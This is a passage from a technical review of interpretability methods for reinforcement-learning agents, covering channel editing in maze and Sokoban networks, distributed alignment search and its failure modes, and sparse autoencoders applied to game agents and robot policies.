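The last row compares equal numbers of channels, because erasing 59 channels would probably do more damage than erasing 37, whatever they contained. Erasing path channels still does about four times as much damage. But the agent can solve some levels without any of its remembered paths, presumably because it can rebuild enough of a plan within a single step.

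The last row also shows that the path channels are not interchangeable. If they were, the remaining 22 should have preserved most of the agent's performance. The channels differ in direction and time horizon, and some directions have few channels. For example, only three of the box channels represent upward pushes, and erasing 37 of the 59 path channels at random would remove all three about a quarter of the time.

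Taufeeque and colleagues also reversed the direction of a probe, as in the reverse predictivity test, by predicting each channel's activations from 17 features of the current board and the upcoming moves. The predicted and true activations had an average correlation of 0.66 for the box channels and 0.51 for the agent channels. Both averages fell below 0.20 when the predictions used only the current board. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 44% of the variance, so simple labels leave much of these channels' activity unexplained. The 21 channels that the researchers could not label had a correlation of 0.40, which suggests that these channels also store some of the plan.

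An automated version of the labelling found similar path channels in four more networks that differed only in their random seeds. This makes the result more secure than if it came from a single network, but all five share a design that processes the board square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues note that another type of network, such as a transformer, might learn to plan differently.

### Channels compared with probes

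Researchers had already trained linear probes on this network, so Taufeeque and colleagues could compare the two kinds of edit. They ran the more lenient test from the 2024 study on 10,000 moves, counting an edit as a success if it induced any alternative action.

| What they edited with | Success for box movement | Success for agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Linear probes | 82.5% | 20.7% |

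The difference between channels and probes is small for boxes, and the reported margins of error (2.1 and 2.5 points) overlap. For the agent's own movement, the channels work more than twice as well as the probes. Editing the box and agent channels together succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing either of two other groups of channels, which hold only the next action, succeeded about 99% of the time, but these channels are so close to the output that the result reveals little about the plan.

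Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low agent scores to moves on which the agent was pushing a box. The agent-movement channels affect its actions only when it isn't pushing one, and the researchers did not exclude the moves on which it was. If the agent was pushing a box on 40% of the moves, the channels' success rate on the remaining moves would be about 89%. The same correction would raise the probes' rate only to about 35%, so it cannot explain the gap between channels and probes.

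They attribute the gap to the probes putting weight both on path channels and on channels that merely correlate with them. To see how this affects editing, suppose the agent acts on channel u, while channel s is a less noisy copy that nothing uses. A probe fitted to predict the plan might have weights of 0.2 on u and 0.8 on s. To raise the probe's score by 1, the minimal edit from the 2024 study changes s by 1.18 and u by only 0.29. The edit makes the probe's output indicate a different plan but barely changes the channel that determines the agent's behaviour.

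Nonlinear encoding does not explain this failure. Setting a few channels to new values is an edit along a direction in activation space, and a linear probe could have had all its weight on those channels. But the fitting procedure rewarded only accurate predictions, so it did not favor that solution. A probe for the cheese's position in the maze network might likewise rely on the channels that are easiest to read, regardless of how much they affect the agent's path.

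Editing also suggested that the Sokoban agent's stored plan does not include the length of each path, even though its training reward included a small penalty for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

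The network's choice of path depends on which one is completed first and most strongly, so it usually picks short paths, which take less time to build. This is a harmless difference between the reward and what the agent's planning process favours. A probe trained to find the preference for short paths could easily miss it, because the preference comes from how activations spread across the board and the network doesn't need to represent it as a separate value.

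### Redundancy as a limit on editing

When a network holds several copies of the cheese's position, the position is easier to read with a linear probe but harder to control by editing activations. The probe needs only one good copy, whereas the effect of editing that copy on behaviour depends on how later layers combine it with the others. If those layers averaged eleven equal copies, changing one would shift the average by only one eleventh of the change. If they used the strongest signal at each location, a large value in one copy could create a new target, but removing the old target would require editing all eleven.

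The maze network behaves somewhat like each of these. One very large activation can attract the agent, and zeroing channel 55 alone only slightly weakens its pursuit of cheese. But modest edits to all eleven channels worked better than any single large edit, which would not happen if only the strongest signal counted.

Taufeeque and colleagues explain why the Sokoban network has so many similar channels. Each operation moves information by only one square, so spreading a plan over channels in several layers lets a path grow by several squares per step. The network also has separate channels for short-term and long-term plans, which accounts for more of the duplication. If an experimenter changed only the short-term channels, the old plan might return from the long-term ones a few moves later.

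A partly successful edit is good evidence that the agent uses the edited information, but the experimenter still has to work out what the edit missed. In the maze, Mini and colleagues could do this by comparing their edits with the effect of moving the real cheese. They had no equivalent test for the top right corner, because it can't be moved. Subtracting the top right vector didn't weaken the agent's tendency to go to that corner, so the main source of its misgeneralized behaviour remains unidentified.

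In the Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box and start on another. They report that moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its choice of plan for no apparent reason. This may be why editing the network with the 2024 probe for the next target had so little effect. In both agents, positions and paths are spread over many individually readable channels, but nobody has found what selects the target.

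## Searching for causal subspaces

In the maze and Sokoban experiments, researchers first found channels or probe directions that track something recognisable, then edited them to see whether behaviour changed. They could instead start from the behaviour and search the activations for directions that, when edited, make the agent act as if it had chosen the other target. This might find whatever selects the target, even if it isn't visible in any single channel.

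The standard method is distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It tests whether a network works like a simple algorithm. For the maze agent, the algorithm might set a variable T to "cheese" or "corner" based on the maze, then step along the shortest path to T.

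The theory of *causal abstraction* defines what it means for a network to implement such an algorithm. The network must produce the same actions as the algorithm and also respond as the algorithm does when someone changes T partway through. The second condition is needed because many algorithms would produce the same actions. Experimenters usually change T with an *interchange intervention*, in which they run the algorithm on a base maze but give T the value it has in another maze, the source. If T is "cheese" in the base maze and "corner" in the source, the algorithm should head for the corner of the base maze.

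The experimenter doesn't know where the network stores T, or whether it does, so the search has to learn a location:

1. Run the network on both mazes and save one layer's activations, h_b for the base and h_s for the source.
2. Choose k directions that have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix R.
3. Replace the base activations with h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b). The result matches the source along the k directions and the base in every other direction.
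4. Let the rest of the network run, and compare its action with the one the algorithm takes after the same swap.
5. Adjust R to make the algorithm's action more likely, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat with many pairs of mazes.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the edited network acts as the algorithm predicts. The experimenter must choose k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it. When Mini and colleagues swapped channels in the maze network, they in effect used an R they had picked by eye.

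### A variable on a diagonal

Suppose a layer with two units encodes the agent's target t, which is +1 for the cheese and −1 for the corner, and the number n of enemies on the screen. Its activations are h = (t + n, t − n). Later layers send the agent to the cheese if the sum of the two units, 2t, is positive.

In the base run, the agent pursues the cheese with two enemies present, so h_b = (3, −1). In both source runs it pursues the corner, once with five enemies and once with none. Swapping in the target from either source run should therefore send the agent to the corner.

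| Swap | Source with five enemies, (4, −6) | Source with no enemies, (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 only | (4, −1), sum 3: cheese | (−1, −1), sum −2: corner |
| Unit 2 only | (3, −6), sum −3: corner | (3, −1), sum 2: cheese |
| Along the diagonal | (1, −3), sum −2: corner | (1, −3), sum −2: corner |

Each single-unit swap works with one source and fails with the other. When the two targets are opposite, they cancel in the new sum, leaving only the difference in the number of enemies. The diagonal swap uses R = (1/√2, 1/√2)ᵀ, which replaces both entries of h_s − h_b with their average. With five enemies in the source, the difference (1, −5) becomes (−2, −2). The new activations, (1, −3), exactly match those of an agent pursuing the corner with two enemies present. Swapping both units would also redirect the agent, but it would copy the source's enemy count of five too.

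Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are either both matching or both mismatched. They found subspaces for the two intermediate judgements, and swaps gave the predicted answer every time. In a language model, they also got a perfect score for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace they found held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the entailment. A search for T in the maze network could go wrong in the same way if it found a subspace that holds the positions of the cheese and the junction.

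### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can succeed even when the network doesn't normally use the swapped subspace. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Unit 1 doesn't affect the output and unit 2 is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from unit 3.

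With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations differ by (4, 0, 4). Swapping along the diagonal of units 1 and 2 adds 2 to each of those units. This gives activations of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the source input had replaced the base input. Unit 1 differs between the two runs but has no effect on the output. The swap turns that difference into a change in unit 2, which does affect the output but is otherwise constant. This activates a *dormant pathway*.

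Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The input sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give something to somebody, and the correct answer is "Mary". They searched for a direction encoding which name came first, both in a block of hidden units that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

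| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the hidden block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
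| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The preference is measured in log-odds, so a fall of 100% leaves the model with no preference on average. In the hidden block, most of the effect depended on a component that is not passed to later layers. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They regard the residual-stream direction as a genuine discovery because it hardly relies on such a component.

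Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a part that those layers don't read. In the copying network, the correct direction is unit 3. Removing its unread part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

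That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the swap give 5 again. The same is true of the dormant direction, because the output reads only one direction in this network. Removing the unread part therefore does not single out the dormant direction here, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions.

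Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing. Their own search flipped about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the hidden block, similar to what Makelov and colleagues had found. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a further experiment on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

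The strongest evidence against the hidden-block direction is that swapping the whole block does not make the model favour the other name. The block may contain two signals that cancel, which the learned swap separates, but they would still have no net effect when the model runs normally.

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect must come from the network. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

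This can happen whenever a network holds an unused copy of a variable. Suppose an agent acts on channel u, and channel s is an exact copy that nothing reads. Both are −1 in the base run and +1 in the source. Swapping the whole state raises u by 2, as does swapping u alone. But swapping along the direction (0.92, 0.38), which is mostly u with some s, raises u by 2.41, and swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.41. A search that rewards larger effects without limit will therefore choose the mixture over u. So searching by effects does not entirely avoid the problem that linear probes had in Sokoban, where they put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

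Tanyel and Ayvaz searched the last state before the output in fourteen language models. With the usual training objective, they found subspaces whose swap had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Further from the output, subspaces found with the usual objective had a larger effect than the whole-state swap at most locations, including some where the whole-state swap had no significant effect.

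A subspace that outperforms the whole space containing it may still be the right location. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 outperformed the whole residual stream, and there is good independent evidence for that direction. But such results mean that a higher score is not stronger evidence that the network uses the variable.

### Joining unrelated directions

A search can also combine two features that the network uses for different purposes. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a search to find a grammatical rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Swaps in the subspace it found strongly changed the language model's choice of verb in the way the rule predicts. The search had combined a direction that distinguishes the subject's gender with another that controls whether the verb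 is plural.

For this they used a slightly more flexible map than the standard method, which allows only rotations. After the rotation, their map could also stretch and skew two of the coordinates, which lets a modest difference in gender produce a large push towards a plural verb. Rotations alone gave weaker results, though a theorem in the same work shows that they can produce the same problem under stricter conditions.

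In a more realistic case, they searched a model for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. The swaps worked well, but erasing the two-dimensional subspace reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not need the subspace, but it is not conclusive, because other components might have compensated for the loss.

This is a serious concern for the maze network. Its activations probably separate mazes with nearby cheese from mazes with distant cheese, and Mini and colleagues showed that adding the top right vector pushes the agent towards that corner. A search could combine the two and appear to find a "which target" variable, even if the network never uses one.

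Plotting the unedited runs can help detect this. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched for real agreement between singular subjects and singular verbs, ordinary sentences already lay on the side of the subspace that produced their own verb. For the invented rule, the direction that separated the sentences was perpendicular to the one that changed the verb. Similarly, if a direction really encodes the maze agent's target, runs to the cheese and runs to the corner should already be separated along it, and moving a run from one side to the other should redirect the agent.

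### Any algorithm fits if the map is nonlinear

All these searches assume that the variable lies along straight directions. To look for a nonlinear one, an experimenter can pass both sets of activations through an invertible function φ, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert back with φ⁻¹. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any such function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, under these assumptions:

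- The possible inputs are countable, as images made of finitely many pixel values are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network's units can be grouped in an order that matches the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

An absurd algorithm for a maze agent illustrates why the theorem holds. The algorithm computes whether the maze has an even number of open squares. It makes the same turns as the network in every ordinary maze, but it turns the other way if someone changes the "even" variable.

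Because each maze produces different activations, φ can act as a lookup table that puts "even" or "odd" in one coordinate and everything else about the maze in the others. Swapping "odd" into an even maze creates a combination that no real maze produces, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activations that make the agent turn the other way. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. If both mazes are even, the swap changes nothing, and the network's ordinary turn is already correct. Therefore, although the agent never counts squares, the "even" variable passes every test.

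Such a φ contains a full description of how the network responds to every input, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn φ from limited data, so the experiments test this by training φ as an invertible neural network. On the name task, φ reached 100% accuracy with language models whose weights were still random. On the same-or-different task, it exceeded 80% with small untrained networks. The theorem does not cover these cases because an untrained network cannot perform the task, so φ apparently learned much of it instead.

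Linear maps gave more sensible results, with scores that rose roughly in step with the language model's ability and approached 100% only once it was fully trained. The researchers say this inclines them to favour a linear representation, but that they cannot justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may partly learn the task.

A linear search might miss a nonlinearly encoded goal, while an unrestricted search would succeed whether or not the network had a goal. So if a linear search fails and a powerful nonlinear one succeeds, this is not evidence that the goal is encoded nonlinearly. Nonlinear probes raised the same problem because they could memorise random labels, but it is more surprising in causal searches because many researchers expected interventions to solve it.

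Generalization seems the most promising restriction. In the name task, maps that worked on new sentences with familiar names failed on names absent from training. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) likewise argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the choice of permissible maps should depend on what helps with generalization and prediction. But a failure on new names shows only that one map is bad, and doesn't settle how much complexity to allow in a map that does generalize.

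Nobody appears to have published a principled limit on the complexity of nonlinear maps. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends partial safeguards, such as assigning each variable a separate group of units and changing several variables at once, but acknowledges that a sufficiently complex map could still pass. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) avoids the issue by using only linear projections.

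### A test for the maze agent

No published work appears to have used distributed alignment search on agents trained by reinforcement learning, either. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), which studies agents with a memory, comes fairly close. Agents starting a new episode typically took about 250 steps to settle into successful behaviour, but only about 50 when given the memory state of an agent that had already settled. Randomising certain dimensions of that state removed the advantage. However, the researchers chose those dimensions by correlation and did not search for a variable that selects a goal.

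The maze network would be a good subject. The runs that Mini and colleagues used for their regression would supply more than five million pairs in which one run reached the cheese and the other did not. But the data are still limited, because all the pairs come from the same 5,239 mazes and a single direction in the layer the team studied has 32,768 entries. An experimenter should generate many more mazes and keep some layouts entirely for testing.

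The pairs also need careful design. Suppose that in the base maze the corner is up from the junction, the cheese is to the right, and the agent goes up to the corner. In the source maze, the agent goes up to its cheese, whose position would fall in the upper corridor of the base maze. After the swap, a subspace that holds different information should have a different effect:

| What the subspace holds | Predicted step in the base maze |
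|---|---|
| Which target the agent pursues | Right, to the base maze's own cheese |
| Where the cheese is | Up |
| Whether there is any cheese | No change, so up |
| The next action | Up |

Swapping a subspace that encodes the distance to the cheese could also make the agent go right, if the cheese is much closer in the source maze. To rule this out, the experimenter could swap the subspace between two mazes in which the agent goes to the cheese from different distances. If the subspace encodes only the choice of target, the swap should not change the agent's behaviour.

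The same search should fail for a nonsense variable, such as whether the number of open squares is even, and on an untrained copy of the network. The experimenter could also use pairs of mazes with identical walls, where a small change in the cheese's position changes the agent's choice. Swapping the whole layer's activations between the two mazes should then redirect the agent, and swapping only the learned subspace should not have a larger effect.

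A linear subspace that passed these tests would be the first good evidence of a variable that selects between an intended goal and a proxy in such an agent. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the choice might emerge at another layer, the network might compare routes without storing a target, or it might store the target nonlinearly. A successful nonlinear search would support the last explanation only if its map worked on new layouts and failed on both the nonsense variable and the untrained network.

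## Sparse dictionaries for agents

A probe needs labels, and a causal search needs a hypothesis about which variable the agent uses. An experimenter who doesn't know what an agent is pursuing may have neither. Dictionary methods need only the agent's activations. They look for a set of directions, called a dictionary, from which a few can be added together to reproduce the activations at any moment. The experimenter then works out what each direction responds to.

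### Object detectors in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers tried an early form of this on an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the original version of CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level. They first worked out how much each activation in a layer contributed to the critic's output, by scaling the activations up from zero to their actual values in small steps and adding up how much each one's change moved the output. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to split these contributions into a handful of patterns that add together.

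In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the patterns matched game objects: buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and characters moving right. Each pattern was close to a single channel, as in the maze network. To check two of them, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer read the corresponding direction. They tallied the causes of the agent's failures across 10,000 levels.

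| Agent | Hit a buzzsaw | Hit a left-moving enemy | Hit a right-moving enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits did specific damage, which is good evidence that the agent uses these directions. The edited agent still avoided many buzzsaws (last row), so the network also has other ways to detect them.

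The results show less about the agent's goal. The researchers edited only hazard detectors, and they measured contributions to the critic, which can assign value to something that doesn't affect the actor's choices. They also pointed out an ambiguity that arises because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the predicted chance of success should rise by 2 points there, the critic could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its output would be the same on every training level.

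The researchers also found that features were easier to interpret when training was more varied. When an agent trained on 100 levels, two of the researchers judged between 4% and 53% of its features interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for 100,000 levels. The researchers suggest that interpretable features form only for things that vary in training, though they call this "highly unproven". If they are right, an agent that always finds the coin against a wall during training may never develop separate features for the coin and the wall.

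### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool is now the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations h. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give a typical version. The encoder turns h into a list of numbers z, one for each of n dictionary entries:

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

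The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the entries' directions u, each multiplied by its number, plus a constant c:

ĥ = c + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₙuₙ

Each direction has length 1. Apart from a rescaling of the numbers, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises nonzero numbers, so most of them end up at zero. Another common version drops the second term and keeps only the k largest numbers. Neither version refers to goals, rewards or actions.

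The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has units, because a network may represent more properties than it has units. It can do this by giving the properties overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. The overlaps cause little interference if only a few properties are present at a time.

SAEs remove the need for labels but still assume linear structure, since the decoder can only add up directions. For the agent that seeks the coin when ab = +1 and the corner when ab = −1, a dictionary could have four entries for a = +1, a = −1, b = +1 and b = −1, with two active in each case and a total penalty of 2λ. It could instead have one entry for each of the four combinations, with a single activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training favours the second dictionary. A linear probe on its four activations would read the goal perfectly, although a linear probe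 on a and b cannot. But no single entry stands for the goal, so someone inspecting the entries would find four combinations of wall colour and door and would still have to notice that the agent seeks the coin in two of them.

An SAE also cannot separate features that always occur together. In the toy platform game, the activations are h = (c, e), and c = e on every training level. A single diagonal entry rebuilds them with one number, √2 × c, while separate entries for the coin (c) and the wall (e) would use two numbers that add up to 2c. The single entry gives the smaller total, so the SAE learns one "coin and wall" entry. Partial correlations can also cause problems. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs mix correlated features when allowed too few entries per input, and can also learn bad mixtures when allowed too many.

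### Dictionaries for two agents trained with reward

DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained SAEs on 24 agents that play the Atari game Ms. Pacman. Each agent is a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward for each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The SAEs took the 512 activations of the second-to-last layer as input and had 2,048 dictionary entries, with up to 50 active at once.

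Between 70% and 85% of the entries never activated in a sample of 2,500 games. That leaves about 310 to 610 live entries for 512 activations, so there is little evidence from the dictionaries that the layer holds many more features than units. If all 50 slots are in use, the average live entry is active on 8% to 16% of frames. DuPlessie considers entries active on more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable, but many live entries were active less often than that, and some made sense on inspection. The best agents tended to have a moderate number of dead entries, and DuPlessie suggests that the number of live entries may approximate the true number of features the game requires.

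There is a more mundane possibility. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that entries often die because a layer's average activation μ is large compared with its variation. The input to an entry's encoder splits into two parts:

w · h = w · μ + w · (h − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, the entry can never activate. If it is only slightly positive, other entries with larger constant parts always take the k available slots. Let γ be the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. With k slots and n entries, the share of entries dead before training is then roughly

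Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant 4.26 applies to a test on 100,000 inputs. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Subtracting the mean first cut the initial death rate from 98% to under 5% on the protein model AlphaFold3.

For DuPlessie's settings, t is about 1.97, so a γ between 3 and 5 would give the observed 70% to 85% share of dead entries. Such a γ is plausible because every frame of the game shows much the same maze, but nobody has measured γ in these agents, and training can revive some dead entries. Retraining the SAEs on centred activations would show whether the dead entries reflect anything about the agents.

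In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that has to work out which of two rules is in force. It sees a board of nine objects and puts them one by one into four buckets. The rules disagree about where each of the four shapes goes. Circles, for example, go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent's only feedback is whether each move was accepted. It first learned to imitate successful moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. It often tries one rule and switches to the other if the first move fails.

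This is close to an agent that switches between targets, but the SAE's loss included an extra term for predicting the agent's action scores, so its entries were partly fitted to behaviour. Tan and colleagues selected and grouped entries that were at least 80% precise for a given shape or bucket. At least one selected entry was active in 78.5% of decisions involving the right shape and in all decisions involving the right bucket. But the groups produced many false positives. When any entry in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time on average.

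The individual entries are more informative about the rules. One is active when the agent opens an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. Another is active when the agent correctly sends a square to bucket 2. Each entry fits one rule but covers only one shape, much as the toy dictionary split the goal across combinations of wall colour and door. The study matched entries to labels but didn't edit the entries, so it doesn't show that the agent uses them to choose a rule.

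### Zeroing features in robot policies

Robot policies provide more causal evidence, but the two main ones, OpenVLA and π0.5, learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Both turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. π0.5 has a backbone that processes images and text, and a separate "action expert" that generates the movements.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of each policy. They ranked dictionary entries either by how sharply their activity changed at key moments, such as a grasp, or by their average activity over the task. They then set the top entries to zero one at a time. Each edit subtracts only that entry's contribution, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place. The table gives the average change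 in task success, in percentage points, with ranges across layers.

| Network | Entries tied to key moments | Most active entries | Random entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one late layer | −19.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, the effect depended on which entries were zeroed, and three of them accounted for nearly all of the drop in performance. In the action expert, zeroing almost any highly ranked entry made the robot fail, which shows that the network is fragile there but is little evidence of what the entries mean. Even OpenVLA's entries were not specific to a task, since zeroing them hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the one they had been chosen for. They probably belong to general skills such as grasping.

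Jin and colleagues also replaced whole layers with their SAE reconstructions. At one OpenVLA layer, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. The missing 0.1% could easily contain the information about which of two targets the agent has chosen, just as a clean goal direction could have a tiny reverse predictivity score.

The test that came closest to a choice of goal used a physical robot, which was instructed to approach either red or yellow chips. Jin and colleagues changed how near the arm came to the correct chips by scaling selected entries in the action expert, but they did not reliably control which colour it approached.

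Ahmed and colleagues had more success with movements. They named an entry after a predefined concept only if the concept was true almost every time the entry was active, and then checked the name on new episodes. For twelve of fourteen movement concepts, holding one named entry at a high value in OpenVLA raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. However, an entry for "move down next" is part of a plan and would be active whichever object was the robot's goal.

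Researchers disagree about whether such entries are general. Swann and colleagues concluded that at most one entry in ten was general and that the rest responded to particular episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this finding to averaging the activations for all parts of an image and instruction before training the SAE.

### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

An SAE's decoder and a linear probe rely on different kinds of linearity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call features linearly *represented* if the activations are a sum of directions, h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ. They call features linearly *accessible* if a weighted sum of the activations recovers each one, so that bᵢ · h is close to zᵢ. When a single unit held the difference of two rarely active features, those features were linearly represented but not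 linearly accessible. Information can therefore be nonlinear in the sense that no weighted sum of the activations recovers it well, even though the network stores it by adding directions.

The gap comes from interference. A probe for feature i computes

bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

If up to k features are active and each lies between −1 and 1, a probe's error stays below ε as long as every overlap bᵢ · aⱼ is below ε/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√d, where d is the number of activations, so d has to grow roughly as k². Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error, linear readout needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) activations, so no other choice of directions does much better than a random one. With nonlinear readouts, on the order of k × log(m/k) activations is enough.

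With a million features and 100 active at once, these formulas give about 20,000 activations for linear reading and 920 for nonlinear reading, ignoring unknown constants. Many language models have layers with about 4,000 activations. But the bound for linear reading requires the probe to work on every possible combination of features. For random directions and a typical combination, much of the interference cancels. The error is then about √(k/d), or 0.16 for a layer of 4,096, which is small enough for most yes-or-no questions about a common feature. A probe for a goal is more likely to fail on particular combinations than on all of them.

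### New combinations of features

Goal misgeneralization tends to appear when familiar things occur in new combinations, such as a coin without a wall next to it. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested linear probes and SAEs on this kind of change with artificial activations. They generated sparse features with values between 0 and 1 and mixed them linearly into fewer activations. The task was to predict whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5, and the test used pairs of features that never occurred together in training.

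In a small example, features 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 never do. A probe for feature 1 can rely partly on feature 2, and this fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3.

The alternative they tested, sparse coding, also uses a dictionary but has no trained encoder. For each new activation vector, it searches for the numbers z that minimise

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

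An SAE's encoder can learn which features usually occur together, whereas this search computes the sparse code for each example separately. With up to 500 features, a linear probe on the raw activations was 83% accurate on new combinations of features. A linear probe on the sparse codes from the search was 92% accurate, and about 97% accurate when the search used the true dictionary. Probes on SAE codes had no consistent advantage over probes on the raw activations.

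The SAE's main fault was its dictionary. Replacing its encoder with the search, while keeping its learned directions, hardly helped. Sparse coding has the same weakness at larger scales. With 5,000 features, the directions it learned were mostly wrong, and it fell behind the linear probe. The true dictionary still gave nearly perfect results, so the information was there, but an experimenter studying a real agent doesn't have that dictionary.

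These activations satisfy the assumptions of sparse coding by construction, but it isn't known whether the activations of game-playing agents do. The training data also included examples of feature 2 without feature 1, which allows a method to learn a separate direction for each. If a coin and a wall always appear together in the data, sparse coding will merge them, as an SAE does.

### Dictionaries against plain probes

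The largest comparison on real networks uses language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline came from the front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average activity differed most between the two answers and fitted a linear probe to them. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods would help a researcher who chooses whichever method does best on validation data.

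With plenty of data, a researcher choosing between SAE probes and ordinary probes would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would fall slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary probes.

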